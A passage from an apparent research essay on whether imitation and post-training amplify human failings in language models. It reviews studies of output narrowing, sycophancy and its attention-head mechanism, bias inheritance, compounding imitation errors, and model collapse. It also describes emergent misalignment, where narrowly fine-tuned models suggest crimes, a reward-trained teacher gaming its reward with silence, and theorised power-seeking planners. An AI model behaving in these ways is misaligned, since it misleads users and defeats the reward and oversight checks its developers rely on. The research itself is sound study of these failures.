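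More training doesn't have this effect by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further from the same base model on trillions of tokens that weren't instructions, had a distance of only 0.168. The prompts could also explain the difference, because the base models needed three worked examples to understand the task, while the post-trained models got none. Jang and colleagues therefore kept the prompt fixed and gradually moved OLMo-2's base weights toward its weights after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The distance rose from 0.236 to 0.317, and then to 0.410 when they moved the weights a quarter further than the fine-tuning had.

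These distances show that post-training concentrates probability on fewer answers, but they don't measure how much it amplifies a human failing, because they compare the model's answers with a distribution given in the prompt rather than with how often people give each answer. People asked for a random number also favor some numbers over others.

### When the demonstrations are narrow

Fine-tuning on demonstrations narrows a model's answers, even though it is imitation. Preference training isn't necessary for this effect. Mistral's distance more than doubled, although its public description includes only fine-tuning on demonstrations.

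The simplest explanation is that the demonstrations vary less than the pretraining text. A perfect imitator of a narrow set of answers looks sharpened compared with its base model, but it is only copying its new demonstrator. Selecting the demonstrations can also build optimization into the data. If the adviser's firm trained a model only on the half of his routine answers that delighted clients most, even a perfect imitator would match the quantilizer with q = 0.5 and flatter twice as often as he does.

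Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the cause in Olmo 3, a later model in the same series. It comes in a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. They gave each model prompts from 15 tasks, drew 16 answers to each prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In this table, changes are percentages of the base model's variety:

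| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

The Think model was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million pieces of reasoning written by just two other AI models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources. This second round typically restored about 40% of the variety that the Think model had lost, so imitating demonstrations doesn't always narrow a model.

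Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, without any demonstrations, left 93% of the variety on average. But the loss can be large on particular tasks. On grade-school mathematics, the Instruct version lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning, as it settled on one way of solving each problem. All of these figures also include some sharpening from decoding, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6.

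Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On one set of programming problems, about 62% of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing. On a test of following exact instructions, only about 17% did, and the rest came from correct answers becoming more alike. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, where there often isn't a wrong answer to remove.

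So the first rise in OLMo-2's distance could come from faithful copying of narrow demonstrations, sharpening during fine-tuning, or both. To tell these causes apart, someone would need to compare the fine-tuned model's answers with many demonstrations for the same prompt. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the model copies people, since other models wrote many of Olmo 3's demonstrations.

### Agreeing with the user

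The adviser's flattery resembles *sycophancy* in language models, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue could be a user's stated belief in a wrong answer, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply in which the model seemed to have already chosen wrongly. They counted a *flip* when a model chose the right answer without the cue and the suggested wrong answer with it.

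| | Flips by base model | Flips by post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the base model almost never followed the cues. These figures count flips, which can happen only on questions a model would otherwise get right, so the ratios also depend on each model's accuracy without the cues. OLMo-2's flip rate on those questions rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after fine-tuning on demonstrations, the largest change at any stage.

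Sharpening can't explain this rise, because Gupta and colleagues recorded only each model's most likely answer, and sharpening never changes which answer that is. Fine-tuning must have shifted probability toward the suggested answers, but the shift may be smaller than the rise in the flip rate. If the suggested answer's probability rose from 45% to 55% on every question, the flip rate would rise from 0% to 100%.

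We also can't tell whether post-trained models are more sycophantic than *people*, because the experiment has no human comparison. People sometimes defer to a confident companion who is wrong, and they might do so more often than a base model that flips 5.3% of the time.

Preference training also rewards models for agreeing with users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), if agreeable answers already tend to get higher rewards, the reward model learns to treat agreement as part of quality, and optimization then makes agreement more common. This mechanism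 is plausible, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the evidence is observational and doesn't cleanly separate the causes.

### Does the base model already have the mechanism?

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that respond to a user's opinion. They studied *attention heads*, components that move information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on the same question with and without a wrong opinion, copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this moved the model back toward the right answer.

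A few heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. On questions chosen because the opinion had changed the model's answer, replacing the outputs of four of the opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

The base model already had most of this mechanism. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same before and after post-training. But the average effect of the post-trained model's ten strongest opinion heads more than doubled during post-training, from 0.051 to 0.116, on a scale where 1 means that replacing a head's output fully restores the right answer. The effect of the heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed (from 0.117 to 0.118), so post-training strengthened the influence of the opinion without changing how the model looks up answers.

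This can be consistent with the tiny flip counts for base models, because an opinion can raise the probability of a wrong answer without making it the most likely one. Doubling the effect can then cause many flips. The two experiments also used different prompts. Chen and colleagues gave the base model the opinion as a bare statement that a certain answer is correct, because a base model may fail to link "I" to the right speaker in a conversation.

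The evidence is weaker for other kinds of cue. Gupta and colleagues used a base model's internal activity to predict on which questions a cue would make the post-trained version change its answer. The activity showed a clear trace of the cue only when the user suggested an answer. For fake earlier replies, misleading examples and irrelevant statements, it predicted little more than it did without the cue. Either the base model lacks much of the mechanism for these biases, or it has the mechanism in a form this method doesn't detect.

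Later training can also introduce a bias that the base model barely shows. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a message in which a user says that a coin toss will decide between a harmless request and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result. Most base models gave heads and tails about equal probability, whichever led to the harmless request. The post-trained models usually favored the harmless result, with probabilities from about 54% in Llama 3.1 8B to 83% in Qwen 2.5 14B.

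In Olmo 3.1 Instruct, the lean appeared at the DPO stage. It never appeared in the Think version of Olmo 3, which also went through DPO. The Instruct version's preference data came from comparing replies in conversations, while the Think version's came from comparing the quality of reasoning. The basis for the comparisons therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

### Where cognitive biases come from

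In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether biases in judgment come from pretraining or from fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two sets of demonstrations, using three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases.

Each test compares answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger a bias. For anchoring, the neutral version asks a manager how much of a budget to allocate. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The difference in answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model shows the usual human bias.

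Models that shared pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared demonstrations. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by demonstrations scored 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. All three scores are low, so the groups overlapped a lot, but the same ordering appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

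Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases mainly come from pretraining. But the pretrained models showed hardly any of the three biases they had selected for close comparison:

| | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a sure thing (certainty effect) | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgments of valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
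| Letting beliefs affect judgments of invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning made most of these biases visible, but their direction depended largely on the pretrained model. After the demonstrations were swapped, most OLMo models still had negative scores on the first two biases, and most T5 models still had positive ones.

This doesn't establish that the models copied the biases from people. OLMo and T5 both learned from human writing, yet they leaned in opposite directions on two biases. They also differ in size and design, which could explain some of the grouping. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned only a limited set of added weights and cut one set of demonstrations from 15 million examples to 350,000. Full training might have had a stronger influence.

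### More systematic error, less random error

An increase in bias doesn't always make a model less accurate. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models to estimate what share of women would find a comment toxic and compared the estimates with women's own ratings. In this table, bias is the average error across comments, ignoring its direction, and variance measures how much repeated estimates differ:

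| | Bias: base → post-trained | Variance: base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.009 → 0.098 | 0.033 → 0.001 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.017 → 0.092 | 0.008 → 0.0005 |

The base models' estimates were right on average but varied widely, while the post-trained models' estimates were consistently off by nine or ten percentage points. A single estimate from a post-trained model was still more accurate overall because the variance had fallen so much. Averaging many estimates would cancel most of the random error but leave the systematic error. The adviser's greedy imitator also has less random error but more systematic error.

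Post-training can also remove human failings. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict roughly 26 million responses by 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason), but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

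Post-trained models matched people's choices less often than base models did. Sharpening alone wouldn't cause this, because it leaves each model's most likely answer unchanged, so post-training must also have changed which answers the models favored. The drop was especially large in reasoning experiments. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models reproduce people's mental shortcuts and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

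Games show a similar pattern. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on more than 10,000 human decisions. The base models were better predictors by nearly 10 to 1 in bargaining and other games with several rounds, where people reward cooperation and retaliate against bad treatment. The post-trained models did better on one-shot textbook games, simple lotteries and the opening round of the longer games, where people act more as theory recommends. A post-trained model would therefore tend to understate human failings in some settings, although it exaggerates others.

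Post-training can also push models in opposite directions. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations where a cultural norm, such as waiting for the host before starting a meal, conflicts with someone's personal preference. Post-training made Llama and Qwen more willing to allow the preference, but made Mistral and DeepSeek more likely to follow the norm.

The findings about pretraining and post-training are compatible if a model can learn a tendency from imitation and post-training determines how strong it is. Llama's opinion heads are the clearest example, since they exist in the base model and have twice the effect after post-training. The cognitive biases also fit, since their direction depends on pretraining and their size on fine-tuning. But the tilted coin shows that some tendencies come almost entirely from post-training.

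### What base models can hide

Base models make an imperfect baseline because they follow instructions poorly. A model that doesn't understand a task can seem unbiased because its answers are unrelated to the cue. In the toxicity experiment, one base model, Gemma 3 27B, gave usable answers for only 19 of 120 comments. OLMo and T5 may have scored near zero because they had no bias, or because they couldn't express one in the test's format. Counting flips only on questions that a model otherwise gets right partly avoids this problem, but the model may still not recognize that a user is talking to it.

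Recent base models also don't learn only from people. Qwen2.5-7B was the only base model that often followed misleading cues, and it did so even more than its post-trained version. According to Gupta and colleagues, its developers used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. That may be why the base model follows these cues, though comparing the two versions can't test this. If so, the comparison for Qwen understates what post-training adds, because the baseline already includes the effects of earlier post-training.

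## Can imitation widen the gap without any sharpening?

Base models come closer to pure imitation than the assistants built from them, but they don't copy perfectly. Even with plain sampling at a temperature of 1, a model that has learned the demonstrator's probabilities imperfectly can make errors more often than the demonstrator. It may assign too much probability to acts that people almost never commit, drift into situations that the demonstrator never faced, guess badly in new situations, or generalize too broadly from narrow examples.

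### Acts that people almost never commit

Suppose the adviser never forges a client's signature, but a model trained on his work does so 1% of the time. If the model divides the other 99% in the right proportions, its average training loss is only −ln(0.99) above the minimum. That is about 0.01 *nats*, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. In general, if the demonstrator commits an act with probability p and the model with probability q, the added loss is

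p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

| Demonstrator's rate | Model's rate | Added loss per answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0.011 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.010 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 0.082 |

Making a one-in-a-million act 10,000 times as common adds slightly less loss than raising the adviser's reckless answers from 10% to 15%. The opposite mistake, making a one-in-a-hundred act one in a million (last row), adds eight times as much loss as the first. A model that is unsure how rare an act is therefore incurs less loss by overestimating its frequency than by underestimating it.

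The total variation bound allows this because 1% is a small probability. But if a reckless answer does 1 unit of harm and a forgery does 1,000, raising the probability of forgery from one in a million to 1% raises the expected harm from forgery from 0.001 units to 10. The adviser's answers to routine questions average only 0.16 units.

Language models make errors of this kind. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that two designs of language model, including the transformer that most of today's models use, gave too much probability to rare, ill-formed sequences and too little to sequences from the language they were learning, especially rare ones. If behavior follows the same pattern, an imitator will show some rare human failings less often than people do and will sometimes do odd things that no person does.

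More data reduces the problem slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, a cautious estimate, puts the chance of something that has never happened in n cases at 1/(n + 2). Getting this below one in a million takes about a million examples of similar situations. A better model may need fewer if it generalizes to forgery from similar things the adviser refuses to do. The training loss alone gives little reassurance, because developers would have to bring the excess loss below about 0.000007 nats per answer to guarantee that a one-in-a-million act doesn't become ten times as common.

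### Errors that build on each other

An imitator that acts many times in a row faces the results of its own earlier actions. Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. If it drifts toward the edge of the road, it has seen few examples of how to steer back, because the driver was rarely there. It may then make a second, worse error.

The classical bound assumes the worst about this. Let a task have H steps, and let the imitator go wrong with probability ε at each step while it remains in familiar situations. After its first error, it gets every remaining step wrong. An error at step h then spoils H − h + 1 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

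ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε · H(H + 1) / 2,

which grows with the square of the length. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an imitator that always recovers gets an average of 0.1 steps wrong out of 100 and 1 out of 1,000. One that never recovers gets 4.9 wrong out of 100 and 368 out of 1,000.

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that error can grow with the square of the length, even in a task with only three possible situations. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that this growth depends on the training loss. The classical analysis counts wrong actions one step at a time, but language models train on log loss, which adds up across steps to the log loss of the whole sequence. A model with a low total therefore has to match whole sequences.

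If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, this lowers the upper bound on the shortfall from the order of H² · log(N) / n to H · log(N) / n, where H is the length of the task, n is the number of recorded demonstrations and N is the number of candidate imitators that training chooses from. If the total score also stays within a fixed range however long the task is, the bound doesn't depend on H. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's shortfall didn't grow as they made the task longer. Simpler tests with generated text mostly gave the same result.

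However, people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues proved that when demonstrators vary like this and every step counts toward the score, squared growth is unavoidable in general, though log loss can avoid it if mistakes are easy enough to recover from. The better result for consistent demonstrators also requires the model to use one rule for every step, because squared growth returns if it has to learn a separate rule for each.

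Errors can grow much faster when a robot moves continuously than when a program chooses from a fixed list of actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors in such tasks can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If every step made a deviation 10% larger, it would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. If the initial deviation were halved, it would reach the same size only about seven steps later, so more recordings of the same kind would hardly help.

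Zhang and colleagues proved that developers can prevent the exponential growth by adding small random disturbances while the expert is acting, because the recordings then show how the expert recovers. If the robot tends to return to its course without correction, the imitator can instead commit to several actions at a time, which gives its errors fewer chances to affect later decisions. In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, carrying out slightly longer runs of actions greatly increased the success rate.

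Text is closer to the milder case because a language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary. In that case, more demonstrations and a lower log loss both reduce the shortfall. By analogy with the robots, examples of people noticing and correcting their own mistakes should be especially useful.

### Acts that an imitator can't rule out

A careful imitator weighs several explanations of the demonstrator's past behavior. The explanations that fit the data mostly predict the same actions in familiar situations but may predict different ones in a new situation, so the imitator has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take.

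Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, showed why this matters for later training. Developers often limit a model's KL divergence from the original imitator during reward training, hoping to keep the model close to what people would do. But a model can stay close to the imitator and still be far from the people it imitates. If the imitator forges signatures 1% of the time, a system that forges one every time has a divergence of ln(100), or 4.6 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the adviser, who never forges anything.

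Cohen and colleagues proved that an ideal imitator that prefers simple explanations always leaves openings of this kind. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any explanation of the demonstrator's behavior.
2. Add a clause to it: after a certain event that has never happened before, pursue the highest reward instead.
3. Until the event happens, both versions make the same predictions, so no data can favor one over the other.
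4. The imitator can therefore prefer the original only because it is simpler. If the extra clause takes 20 bits to describe, the altered version gets about a millionth of the original's weight.
5. Once the event happens, a reward-seeking system can follow the altered version at a total cost of about 20 bits (14 nats), however long it continues.

More data hardly raises this penalty. Data can rule out the altered version only for events that have already happened, and there is always some fairly simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A better model doesn't remove the problem either, because the theorem already assumes an ideal reasoner.

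To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a system to play a teacher, with Mixtral, a base model, as the student. They rewarded the teacher according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Over a whole conversation, the teacher could diverge from Mixtral's own predictions by at most 20 nats. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply counted as neutral, which gave the teacher half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of the 20 nats in the first few turns, after which silence was roughly what Mixtral would have predicted anyway.

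With an allowance of 10 nats, the teacher went silent less often. Another language model compared transcripts and picked the untrained teacher over the trained one in 89% of pairs with the larger allowance and 85% with the smaller one. An allowance of 10 nats permits behavior that Mixtral assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent while the student apologizes for bothering them.

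The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence was a simple way to get high reward here, but high-reward behavior may not be simple in general. The failure also depended on the reward, since Mixtral is unlikely to produce such long silences through sampling alone. Uncertainty about new situations may therefore add only a little misconduct to a pure imitator, but later reward training may exploit that uncertainty.

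Their proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It considers every explanation that is still plausible and gives each response the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks a person. For example, two explanations of the adviser might disagree about a new kind of question:

| | Sound | Flattering | Reckless | Ask for help |
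|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Second explanation | 50% | 45% | 5% | |
| Cautious imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, this imitator never does anything more often than the demonstrator would. A reward-seeking system that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. More data helps again here, because requests for help become rarer as the explanations come to agree.

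Nobody knows how to build an exact version of this for large models. Developers could train several models and treat them as the explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all of the models might miss the same possibility. The method also works best when people are available to answer queries.

### Broad lessons from narrow examples

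In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code. Afterward, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they found this in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

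This fine-tuning was still imitation, and other kinds of bad examples have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice led to misconduct in other areas, and none of the matching sets of good advice did. The model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

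Smaller models can show the effect too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) trained four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice from the same fields.

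Wang and colleagues explain the effect by the characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. A malicious or sarcastic character makes bad advice about cars more likely, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss. But the same character gives bad advice on other subjects too. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that was strongest on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

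Whether this counts as amplification depends on the demonstrator. If a person kept handing over insecure code without a warning, we might reasonably distrust that person's advice on other subjects. But the examples don't show how often the person would recommend robbing a bank, so we have no original rate to compare with the model's. A model trained only on the adviser's flattering falsehoods might learn to lie about everything, even if the adviser is honest outside work.

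The evidence is also weaker for imitating *people*, because other AI models wrote most of the bad examples. Vetter and colleagues collected human-written web pages about villains, domination and similar themes, turned each page into an answer to a suitable question, and fine-tuned three models on the results. At most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the models often became incoherent. When the training data was instead new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4% and few answers were incoherent. The format of the examples or the way AI models phrase things seems to matter as well as the subject. Wang and colleagues likewise found that training on human-written data led to broad misconduct only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned.

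Larger models show the effect too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, comparing insecure code with secure code and sampling at a temperature of 1. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. Three more, including two base models, showed it in one run. Across all 13 models, the effect grew with size (correlation 0.67). All 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice showed the effect, though medical advice is also closer than code to the test's questions about harm.

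Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation with size. They trained eight models on 13 datasets, also sampled at a temperature of 1, and scored eight kinds of misconduct from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, while models trained on matching good examples stayed near zero. This is compatible with the correlation in the other study, which came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, because the largest model in this test had 70 billion. Some of the differences may also have other causes. Ministral lost some general ability, which can lower its scores, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen's unusual design.

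One of the original controls didn't work in a smaller model. In Nadaf's experiments with a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material. GPT-4o apparently distinguished malice from teaching, but a model of this size may not.

More examples of the same narrow kind can make the problem worse. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere, so stopping training early avoided the wider misbehavior while keeping an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried various training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and found no strong run that behaved better in general with a similar or lower training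 loss. Stopping early may therefore work partly because the model learns the examples less well.

Good examples are a more reliable remedy. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in the model trained on insecure code to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. The same amount of good health advice left 0.5%. Mixing good and bad examples from the start also helped, but misalignment still appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

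### Human planning without human limits

In 2019, the AI researcher David Krueger described another way imitation can go wrong. People plan, so a model that predicts their decisions well may learn to plan too, but it probably won't plan in exactly the same way. A person might look only a few months ahead, or stop once a result is good enough. A model that learned to plan without these limits might seek power and resources, which are useful for almost any goal.

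Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data. Even if people happened to act optimally in a few contexts, adding optimal planning for those cases would make the model's explanation more complicated. Developers also couldn't easily cause the problem by training only on optimal actions, since people can't generally recognize them.

Cohen and Hutter argue that even a messy learning process is unlikely to learn the wrong explanation just because the two are similar. Training scores an explanation by how well it predicts the data, regardless of how close it is to a better one. If a small change would improve the predictions, an advanced learner will probably make it.

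This reply works best when the limits affect the recorded decisions. If a person often turns down plans that would pay off in ten years, a model that ignores the limit will predict badly. But if the consequences of every recorded decision arrive within a week, a model that plans a week ahead and one that plans ten years ahead may predict the same actions. The proof about unprecedented events depends on a similar tie between models, so the two arguments are more alike than they seem. A sampling imitator may give the unlimited planner very little weight, as Cohen and Hutter expect, but a system that seeks rewards could still exploit that weight.

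Emergent misalignment shows that models can learn something much broader than their examples require. However, those models were trained only briefly on narrow data, while Cohen and Hutter discuss an advanced learner that has to explain everything people do. More data should reduce Krueger's worry if it includes decisions that reveal the limits, such as turning down power or leaving a job half optimized because it was good enough. A better model should learn those limits more reliably, but it can't infer a limit that never affected its data.

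## What happens when models learn from model output?

Collecting more data reveals more about human behavior only if people produced that data, and a growing share of the text that developers can collect comes from earlier models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the web pages open to automated collection contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, and it ranged from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked. These figures count pages, so the share of words could be quite different. If a model exaggerates a pattern, a later model trained on its output may learn the exaggerated version and exaggerate it further.

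### How far a loop can drift

Taori and Hashimoto analyzed a loop of this kind, in which people and models both label new photos:

1. Train a model on examples that people labeled.
2. Collect m new examples that people label and k that the model labels.
3. Add them to all the earlier data, train a new model on everything, and return to step 2.

Suppose training never makes a model more biased than its data by more than d. Taori and Hashimoto proved that however many rounds the loop runs, the average amplification stays at or below

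d · (m + k) / m.

If d is 0.02 and models label 80% of the new examples, (m + k)/m is 5 and the limit is 0.10. If models label half of them, the limit is 0.04.

A short argument shows where the formula comes from. Let A be the largest amplification that the models reach. In the long run, a share k/(m + k) of the data comes from models and carries at most this amplification, while the human examples carry none. The next model adds at most d, so

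A ≤ A · k/(m + k) + d,

and solving for A gives the limit. The further the models drift, the more the new human examples pull the data back, until the pull balances the bias that training adds.

The theorem assumes people keep labeling as they did before the models existed. It also requires d to cover any mix of data the loop might produce, not just the original data. A model that samples meets this second condition if it stays within total variation distance d of its training data, but sharpening can make d much larger.

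For example, suppose people show some failing 60% of the time, and there is only one alternative. The models learn perfectly but write at a temperature of 0.5, and they supply half of the new examples. The first model shows the failing 69% of the time. Its output raises the rate in the data, which raises the next model's rate, until the data settle at 75% and the models at 90%. The data stop changing there because 75% is halfway between the people's 60% and the models' 90%. This temperature never adds more than about 15 points in one round, so the theorem's limit is 30 points, and the models reach it. If people showed the failing 40% of the time, the models' rate would instead fall to 10%. With plain sampling, neither rate would change on average.

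### Three experiments with feedback

Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks. The most stable was classifying small pictures, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures the classifier labeled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when models labeled 80% of the new examples, and by 0.3 points when they labeled half. As with Nakkiran and Bansal's networks, always choosing the top label hardly changed how common each label was. The classifier's accuracy also improved, because the training set grew tenfold.

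Gender labels in the imSitu photos were much less stable. In the activities where the first model had already raised women's share from 70% to 90%, the share reached 97% after 16 rounds when models labeled 80% of the new examples, and 95% when they labeled half. Activities that leaned toward men became more male. Most of the exaggeration was there before any feedback, but feedback then cut men's remaining share by at least half. The theorem doesn't give a useful limit here because, with d at 0.20, it allows at least 40 points of amplification, and women's share could rise only 30 points from 70%.

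In the third task, GPT-2 completed sentences for 13 rounds, and 80% of the new completions came from the models. A classifier flagged toxic completions. Taori and Hashimoto tracked repetition by counting quotation marks, since the repetitive completions tended to contain many of them.

| | Sampling: first → last model | Beam search: first → last model |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 → 0.6 | 2.5 → 5.7 |
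| Toxic completions | 14.5% → 14.5% | 14.5% → 11.5% |

The sampling used top-p with p = 0.9, which mildly sharpened the distribution. Repetition grew much more under beam search and exceeded the theorem's limit. Taori and Hashimoto had calculated that limit from the first model's error, and beam search presumably added more bias in later rounds. Only 23% of completions in the human text were toxic, so beam search, which favors likely text, made them rarer.

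### Why rare behavior disappears

Plain sampling preserves the average rate of a behavior, but some behaviors can still disappear. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, used *model collapse* to describe how models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose the original distribution. They showed that this happens even if every model learns its data exactly and samples faithfully.

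Suppose each model learns only from M outputs of the model before it and copies their proportions exactly. An answer that turns up about once in M outputs has a 37% chance of being missing from the next dataset. If it is missing, no later model can produce it. The shares of more common answers drift up and down by chance until only one answer is left. Each answer's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

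On the adviser's routine questions, such a chain of models ends up always giving the same kind of answer, with a 60% chance that it is sound, a 30% chance that it is a flattering falsehood, and a 10% chance that it is reckless. The average harm across many chains is still 0.16, as the argument for imitation implies. But people would be using models from only one chain, and that chain might end up always giving reckless answers.

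Total collapse takes a very long time with realistic amounts of data. On average, the chance that two answers from the same model differ falls by a fraction 1/M per round, where M is the number of examples in each round. With 100 examples, that chance halves in about 69 rounds, but with a million it takes about 690,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the expected time to total collapse is proportional to the number of examples times the entropy of the original data. They conclude that, if this simple mathematical model is accurate, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

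Rare behavior can disappear much sooner. Some of it will be mistakes, such as a slip that one nurse in a million makes. But rare good behavior is just as likely to disappear, and Shumailov and colleagues point out that unlikely events are often relevant to marginalized groups.

Real models also make errors in learning, and these can build up. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, and then trained each new model on text from the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have written. The researchers generated the text with beam search, so part of the decline probably comes from sharpening. When each round included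 a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

### When human data stay in the mix

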